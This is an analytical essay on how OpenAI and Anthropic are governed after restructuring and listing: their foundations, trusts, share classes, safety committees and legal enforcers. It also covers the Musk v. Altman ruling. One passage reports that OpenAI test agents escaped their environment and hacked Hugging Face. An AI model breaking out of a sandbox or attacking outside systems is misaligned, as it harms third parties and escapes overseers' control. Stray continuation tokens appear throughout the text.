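*OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its nonprofit mission during the restructuring. The evidence is a change in the short mission statement on OpenAI's annual tax return. In its *Form 990 (2024)*, the mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety.

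The nonprofit's legal purpose did not change in this way. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written months before the restructuring, quotes the same words from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. The memorandum then required the foundation to keep that mission and the company to adopt an identical one. Delaware's attorney general described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

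OpenAI removed the word from a summary but not from the charter its directors must follow, so the legal duties are the same. On safety, the new rule against considering profits is more specific than the old wording. It is still fair to criticize an AI company for dropping safety from its description of itself, and the summary may reveal something about its priorities.

### A rich charity that has just begun to give

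The nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, a total of $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing.

Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, labor groups and philanthropies. They argue that nobody knows whether 26% was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, because no independent appraiser confirmed it. This claim looks too strong given the official documents. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser to analyze the deal, and OpenAI says its board also had independent financial advisers. But OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the old profit caps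 or the new warrant for outsiders to check whether 26% was fair. California's agreement depends on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that an earlier petition over its charitable assets contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. The figures support OpenAI's position to some extent, since few charities have ever owned anything so valuable, but they can't show whether the nonprofit should have received more.

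The foundation's giving started small but has grown quickly. OpenAI's tax return for 2023 lists $2.6 million in grants under one set of charitable programs. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 groups working on youth technology training, mental health support for veterans, AI literacy and other causes (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). It took about eight months to approve that amount, and by early December it had paid out several hundred million dollars (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

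The foundation appears to have kept its promise early, but the amount is only about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. A private foundation of the same size would generally have to pay out 5%, or more than $8 billion. The foundation has a reasonable excuse, because nearly all its wealth is in shares of a private company, which are hard to sell in large amounts. It has also committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, but gave no timetable when it announced this.

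Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation might avoid funding safety research that could find faults in OpenAI's models, and might prefer job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Grants for AI literacy could conceivably win OpenAI customers, while grants to help veterans would not. Even perfectly chosen grants would be little evidence of whether the mission comes before profit, because the company gives up no revenue when the foundation donates money.

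### When safety costs the foundation money

If the SSC delayed an important model because of a safety problem and OpenAI's value fell by 5% as a result, the foundation would lose about $7 billion, based on the $140.2 billion its equity was worth at the end of 2025. That is seven times the grants it promised in March 2026 and about 170 times what it gave in 2025. Assuming the foundation still owned 26% of the company, the other shareholders would lose roughly $20 billion in total. The foundation's warrant would also lose value, probably by more than 5%, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

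The amounts have probably grown since. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives a valuation of $852 billion. At that price, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion, and a 5% fall in that valuation would cost the foundation about $11 billion.

The rule on safety decisions requires directors to ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the foundation. But a director could argue for an early release on charitable grounds, as one of Larkfield's might, because $7 billion could pay for a lot of medical research. The memorandum doesn't explicitly rule out this argument. The directors could prevent it by adopting a rule that bars the committee from considering future grants.

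OpenAI sees the connection between money and mission as an advantage. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor defends a plan in which the nonprofit would control the company and "share directly in its success". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the company has said this lets the foundation's giving grow with the business. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed and could bias the SSC.

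The warrant should also make the foundation cautious about accidents that would damage OpenAI itself. It expires after 15 years, so a disaster that ruined the company before then would make it worthless, while a delay of a few months might not matter much. The foundation's financial interest gives it less reason for caution when the harm would fall mostly on other people, or when a delay would give a competitor a lasting advantage. Its duty and its financial interest are most likely to conflict in those cases.

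### Preparing to sell shares to the public

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed the first papers for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Dina reports that it may list as soon as 2027. Aguilar and Bracy say OpenAI would be the first American charity to take a company it controls public. Their coalition asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They warn investors that the foundation must put the mission above the share price, whereas Weissman thought the foundation's control was an illusion. Both warnings could be justified, because the foundation has real powers but has rarely used them in public.

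OpenAI is preparing to go public while its growth is below its own plans. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. A delay for safety would hurt more in such a period than when sales were rising quickly. After a listing, everyone, including employees with stock, could also see from the daily share price how investors valued each delay.

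A listing would also help the foundation by making it easier to sell shares and diversify. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell its whole 26% and still appoint the company's board through the Class N stock. If it sold half, a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $3.5 billion instead of $7 billion. It would have more cash for grants and less reason to fear the SSC's decisions.

But those ordinary shares also help protect the directors it appoints. Removing a director takes two-thirds of all the shares, so if the foundation votes its 26% against removal, other shareholders need about 90% of the rest. If it sold all its ordinary shares, they would need only two-thirds. The foundation could still fill any empty seat, and no more than a third of the board could be removed per year, but investors who disliked a cautious board could remove directors more easily.

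## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary investors and no nonprofit parent, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 19, 2026. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders control the election of the other three. The trustees have no claim on the company's profits, so a delay for safety would cost the trust nothing, whereas it would cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars. But the trust has no fortune to spend, and people inside the company may be able to overrule it.

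### The trust announced in 2023

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, the trust exists to help ensure that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Those goals include investors' returns as well as the mission, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's stated purpose is weaker than a charity's duty to pursue its mission, because trustees could approve a profitable compromise and still fulfil the trust's purpose.

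When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It gave the trust a new class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove some directors. The number of directors the trust could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised more money. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

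Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. Most Danish foundation boards also choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

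Four people held the trust's five positions when Anthropic listed its shares. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviewed the prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

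The fifth position became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic had announced his appointment as a trustee only that January. Even a trustee without shares has a financial reason to please the company if they might later want a job there. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic, which may simply have hired him for his experience. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove doubts about whether the prospect of a job had influenced them.

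### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

The trust's designers deliberately made it possible to change. Their article *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to do so. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' bad decisions. The required majority would increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

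The main criticism of the trust concerns the last route. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because it had not published the details. If a modest majority of investors could abolish the trust, it could elect directors only as long as investors approved of its choices.

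Later documents give part of the answer. Longterm Wiki, a site that relies on AI to check its entries, reports in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that an earlier charter set the threshold at 85% of the voting power starting in November 2025. Before then, according to the same entry, one of two possible routes required 75%. A few large investors and the founders together might have reached even these high thresholds.

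Anthropic changed its charter again in September 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, and loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also not public, might have restricted which directors the trust could choose.

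Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the critics were correct that others could override the trustees, but outside investors are no longer the main threat. The trust's strength would then depend on how many employees would have to agree and whether they could act fast enough to stop a particular decision.

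### Five classes of stock

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which separate profits from votes more thoroughly than OpenAI's shares do.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |
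| F | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust | None | Elects a majority of the directors |

By Zinner's account, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing, and neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. If a partner such as Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares. OpenAI's Class N stock is unrelated to Anthropic's and gives the OpenAI Foundation its power over directors.

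Classes F and T each consist of a single share. The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however much new stock Anthropic issues, and even if the founders give away nearly all their other shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders therefore hold a majority of the general vote with roughly 10% of the cash-flow rights.

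The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes and wanted them as protection from outside shareholders. In September the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan for extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

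### Who chooses the directors

The trust's single share elects four of the seven directors, and neither the founders nor public shareholders can vote on those seats. Zinner notes that one of the four needs an additional approval. If the founders or other directors give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, which is not a majority.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. For about five months, the trust did not use its right to elect a majority of the board, and Dario Amodei could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

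The founders decide who fills the other three seats, since their share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will not normally change any result. But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders could decide the result.

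The trust can elect most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and means its nominating committee need not be fully independent. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei, a founder, learns early who will supervise the company, though the notice requirement does not let her block the appointment.

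### Who could delay a profitable model

It is not clear who would make the final decision if Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer in the prospectus, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release.

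Accounts of the trust's own powers differ. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops describes a weaker right in the charter, which requires Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops assumes the notice is meant to let the trust respond through the directors it elects.

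That would be an indirect way to stop a release. If the question reached the board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. The board has a safety and risk committee, and loops's list suggests that the trust elected both its members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the four directors sided with the managers, the trustees could replace those directors, but finding new ones takes time, and the model might be on sale before the new directors voted.

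The founders and employees could also try to overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote but reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and if Mowshowitz is right, they also have a formal role in overruling the trustees. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but an employee who also owns ordinary shares would gain from a profitable release.

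### What Anthropic tells investors

The first page of the prospectus states that directors must weigh other interests besides those of investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Given these disclosures, an investor who later sued over a costly delay would find it hard to claim they had not been warned.

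Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the sacrifices the company would make for safety, because Anthropic wants to appear committed to a large mission but otherwise like a normal business. Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would take other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI.

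A reasonable argument for waiting for others is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies might take its customers. But Anthropic could use the same argument to excuse almost any release. Under this policy, the mission would cost investors money mostly when competitors were also losing money.

The clearest example of Anthropic risking revenue is its dispute with the Pentagon, which Nolan lists among the risks in the prospectus. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the designation by dropping its conditions. The stand may have won it some customers and staff, so the net cost is uncertain. The dispute is evidence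 of what the company's leaders will risk for their principles, but not of whether the trustees could make them take a risk they opposed.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and investors had bought 1.127 billion of them when the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

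So investors paid nearly $120 billion in total for shares that give them almost no control. This weakens the argument that a company must give up control of its mission to attract capital, at least when investors expect it to grow very fast. Such terms are not unusual. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

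A company can face commercial pressure even from investors whose shares carry no votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), so a safety delay that reduced revenue could make some of that money harder to obtain. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to influence the company. Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year after September 2026. The cash from the listing should cover that, so for now Anthropic could probably afford a delay.

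### Trustees with nothing to lose and little to spend

If a safety delay cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, the trustees would lose nothing. They also have no grants to protect, so they have no charitable reason to prefer an early release.

The trustees' single share also pays no dividends, so it gives them no income to hire engineers or commission tests. At least three of the four have demanding jobs elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation is very wealthy and can require OpenAI to provide the staff it needs. Financial independence helps Anthropic's trustees judge a risk fairly only if they know about it. Without resources like the foundation's, they would depend mainly on the company for information about its models, as OpenAI's directors did when they came to distrust what Sam Altman told them.

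In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust and holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company. The fund may give money to charities and possibly to people whose jobs AI has replaced. Its shares were worth about $75 billion on November 20. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, the fund would lose nearly $4 billion, but it could not vote against the delay.

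Anthropic's arrangement resembles Bosch's, in which a charity holds most of the capital and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. In both companies, the people who spend the money cannot use votes to demand more of it. But Anthropic's trust has only the right to elect directors, and its trustees come mostly from other fields, whereas Bosch's trust includes people who used to run the business.

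### Founders as a safeguard or a rival

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The case for giving them control is that trustees alone could easily fail, because they might misunderstand the technology or eventually give in to pressure from investors. With a majority of the general vote, the founders can defeat investors' proposals and keep three seats on the board, so an investor who wanted a less cautious company would have to defeat both the founders and the trust. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 partly because the company's managers opposed them, and a trust with the founders' support would be much harder to resist.

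Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the price on November 20, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. A 5% fall would cost each of them about $1.1 billion on paper, but only a little over $200 million of that, still a very large sum, would come from the fifth they plan to keep. A founder who intends to give billions to good causes can also argue sincerely, as the OpenAI Foundation can, that a higher share price would help those causes.

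The objection is that the founders also run the company, so their control protects the mission only while their judgment is sound. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but points out that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group. The trust's most important job is to resist the founders when they are wrong, which it can hardly do if they can gather enough employees to overrule it.

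Founder control is therefore a good second safeguard against investors, but a poor one against the founders' own mistakes. It would be better if only people who neither manage Anthropic nor own its shares could overrule the trust, although the company would then have less protection against foolish trustees. The 2023 failsafe was meant to guard against that danger, which exists because trustees choose their own successors and could become incompetent without anyone being able to vote them out.

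The balance will change as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, so investors would need longer to replace directors. The trust's share has no expiry date. If it passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but a PBC's directors only have to balance that benefit against profit. The trust would matter most after the founders had gone, when none of them would be there to support or overrule it.

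## Who can enforce the mission

Suppose Larkfield's foundation lets the company launch its unsafe product early because the directors want the extra $80 million. Customers injured by the product can sue over their injuries, but neither they nor campaigners can sue the foundation's directors for neglecting its purpose. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular case standing, and very few people have standing to enforce a charity's purpose.

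American law generally doesn't let a charity's beneficiaries sue to enforce its mission, mainly because they are so numerous and loosely defined. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, anyone in the world who disliked a decision could take the directors to court, and the charity would have to pay for its defense. The law instead lets the state attorney general act for the public. Most other people can only ask the attorney general to act, as a group of nonprofits did in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*.

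| Possible enforcer | Legal power | Information | Main reason not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can sue the charity's directors | Can demand documents | Many other charities to supervise |
| Fellow director | Can usually sue the other directors | Board papers and meetings | Would be suing colleagues |
| Donor | Usually none, unless the gift had conditions | Little before a lawsuit | Cost, with no personal gain |
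| Shareholder of a public benefit corporation | Can sue the company's directors, if the stake is large enough | Mostly what the company publishes | Winning could lower the share price |
| Securities regulator | Can require disclosure to investors | The company's filings, including confidential drafts | Its job is to protect investors |

### Directors and donors

A charity's directors know the most about what it does, but they would be suing over decisions they probably voted for. A director who objects is more likely to resign, and former directors generally can't bring such a case. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the former directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, testified about the dismissal in 2026, but in someone else's lawsuit. Today the nonprofit directors best placed to object are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who don't sit on the company's board.

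Donors have less power to enforce a charity's mission than many of them probably expect. A completed gift belongs to the charity, and unless the gift came with conditions, the donor normally has no more right to sue than a stranger. Even so, a donor made the most serious attempt so far to enforce OpenAI's mission in court.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. His two main claims at trial were that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had accepted money for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose (breach of charitable trust), and that they had profited unfairly from doing so (unjust enrichment). Brockman said at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*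 (2026). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach when it invested $10 billion in 2023.

Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and one of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

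The fullest account of the three-week trial in Oakland is the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. Altman and Brockman said Musk had left after failing to get control, and had sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

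The jury never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 claim was too late if the three years had begun before August 2021. OpenAI argued that they had, because Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he claimed had removed the caps on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early over this question because it depended on disputed facts.

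On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found after less than two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the verdict, according to The Decoder (2026).

The finding that Musk's claim came too late did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, though people on both sides talked as if it had. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity.

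Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks appeals on this kind of point are very rarely possible because the rule is usually clear. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect any appeal to concern a narrow question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If so, a win for Musk would only reopen the case.

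Murray and Andhov also think the case shows that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. The deadline for suing is a particular problem when a mission erodes in steps. In 2019 OpenAI's investors had capped returns and a nonprofit board above them, so a donor who sued then could have shown little harm. By the time the harm looked serious, the first steps were several years old. An attorney general has longer to sue, because California's Government Code allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust.

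Musk had a conflict of interest in defending OpenAI's mission, since a ruling against OpenAI would have helped xAI. But few donors could have afforded the case, and the trial produced information that the public probably would not have had otherwise, including Kolter's account of the safety committee's two requests for delay. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", according to Not For Private Gain. That description is strange because the foundation has the power to halt a model's release.

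### The attorney general's powers over OpenAI

During the trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He has some room to do so because, in the October 2025 memorandum, he agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts, and he reserved all other rights.

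The memorandum also gives Bonta's office some practical tools:

- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Members of a foundation board committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter.
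- The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense.
- The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement unless the attorney general consents.

Some of these tools are weaker than they look. The notice requirement doesn't give officials a veto, so an official who opposed a change would have three weeks to talk the foundation out of it or go to court. The foundation has to pay for experts only when they review a change that requires notice, so California might have to pay if it wanted experts to examine a dangerous model. The memorandum also sets no fines or other penalties. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a promise, but the order would come too late if the promise concerned a model customers were already using.

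Attorneys general have only indirect power over safety decisions, because they supervise the charity and not the company. Not For Private Gain explains that they could in principle intervene if the foundation failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. To win a case over a release, an attorney general would have to prove why the committee allowed it. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to record its reasons, and Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to insist on a written record for important decisions.

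An attorney general who relies on quarterly meetings with managers might learn of a safety problem late, because the managers may not have noticed it themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement.

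The public knows even less. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and rated it compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it found no sign of a breach, and rated three as potentially broken, including the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. None of the content of OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general is public.

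### Too few staff, or too political?

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz feared that regulators had too little money to police OpenAI. Others worry that elected officials will act in their own political interests. The attorney general who stopped the Hershey sale was running for governor at the time and may have done so.

The California memorandum gives some support to the second worry. It opens by describing OpenAI's jobs, growth and tax revenue in the state, and the first commitment it lists is to keep both headquarters there. An official who has bargained for a company's jobs may hesitate to ask a judge to delay its main product, although staying does keep OpenAI close to California's courts. OpenAI has also tried to get the attorneys general to act against its opponents. In April 2026 it urged California and Delaware to investigate Musk for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior",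 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

The best evidence against the skeptics is that OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California looked into it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 in response to news of the plan, and hired independent lawyers and a bank. California demanded information about the plan and the value of OpenAI's assets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) credits the two offices with prompting OpenAI to drop the plan. Jennings has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI (2025) also mentioned the talks with both offices when it explained the decision in a letter to California.

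SoftBank's finance chief said of the reversal that "nothing has really changed" from the investor's perspective. But this was months before the attorneys general secured the final terms, including the rule against considering profits in safety decisions.

Despite their limited staff, two state offices changed the plans of one of the world's most valuable private companies. They could do so because OpenAI needed their agreement before its funding deadlines, and they could withhold it. They have since lost that advantage. Now they have to discover a breach, prove it and sue while the company carries on. Regulators of insurer and hospital conversions had the same difficulty, and were much better at setting a price before a sale than at enforcing promises after one.

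In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the California attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. The attorneys general could also regain some leverage if a stock market listing involved weakening the foundation's rights, since they would have to be notified first.

### Shareholders and the securities regulator

In Delaware, shareholders can sue over a neglected public benefit only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion. Microsoft and the foundation own much more than that, but most employees would have to join with many other shareholders to reach it. If OpenAI went public, the threshold would fall to $2 million, so a wealthy campaigner could buy enough shares to sue.

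Suing to enforce the mission would be expensive for a shareholder and would mainly benefit others. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and winning a case that delayed a profitable model might reduce the value of the shareholder's own stake. In the first Delaware ruling on these duties, the stockholders who sued MPower's directors mainly wanted a better price for themselves. The court's deference to the directors in that case would also make it hard to win on the public's behalf.

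The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make a company tell investors the truth about its governance, but it can't make a foundation use its votes. In 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI discloses each governance risk and its possible financial consequences. Aguilar and Bracy argue that many investors will be surprised to learn that a charity controls the company. They also object to an SEC proposal to reduce disclosure for larger listings, because OpenAI's valuation could reach $1 trillion.

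The coalition presents this as investor protection, but disclosure could help the mission too. As with Anthropic's prospectus, a clear warning would make it harder for shareholders to complain about a delay. The filing might also reveal the contract that defines the safety committee's approval right, a document OpenAI has kept private. The SEC would have some leverage because delaying the offering would hurt OpenAI. Analyst Nate Elliott told Fortune (2026) that the company "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs.

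In May 2026, ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC about Altman's conflicts of interest. They warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Their letter shows that officials outside California and Delaware can take an interest in OpenAI, though here they were protecting pensioners' money.

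### Anthropic has no charity to supervise

No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general cannot use charity law to question a decision to release a model. Not For Private Gain later noted that under OpenAI's original plan to end its nonprofit's control, "only shareholders would have recourse" if the company grossly disregarded its mission. Anthropic is in roughly that position now. Anthropic and certain stockholders can also sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient.

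Anthropic's shareholders can easily meet the Delaware threshold because the company is listed. At the November 20, 2026 price, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund should also qualify, since the threshold depends on shares rather than votes. The fund would have more reason than most investors to care about the mission, but a costly delay would reduce the value of its shares too. The trust probably couldn't sue as a shareholder, because its single share has no claim on profits and presumably little market value. It would have to replace directors instead.

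If Anthropic misled investors in its prospectus about how it handles safety, the SEC or the investors could also act under securities law. They would have to show that a statement was false or misleading, which is difficult when a company has promised only to balance its mission responsibly against other goals.

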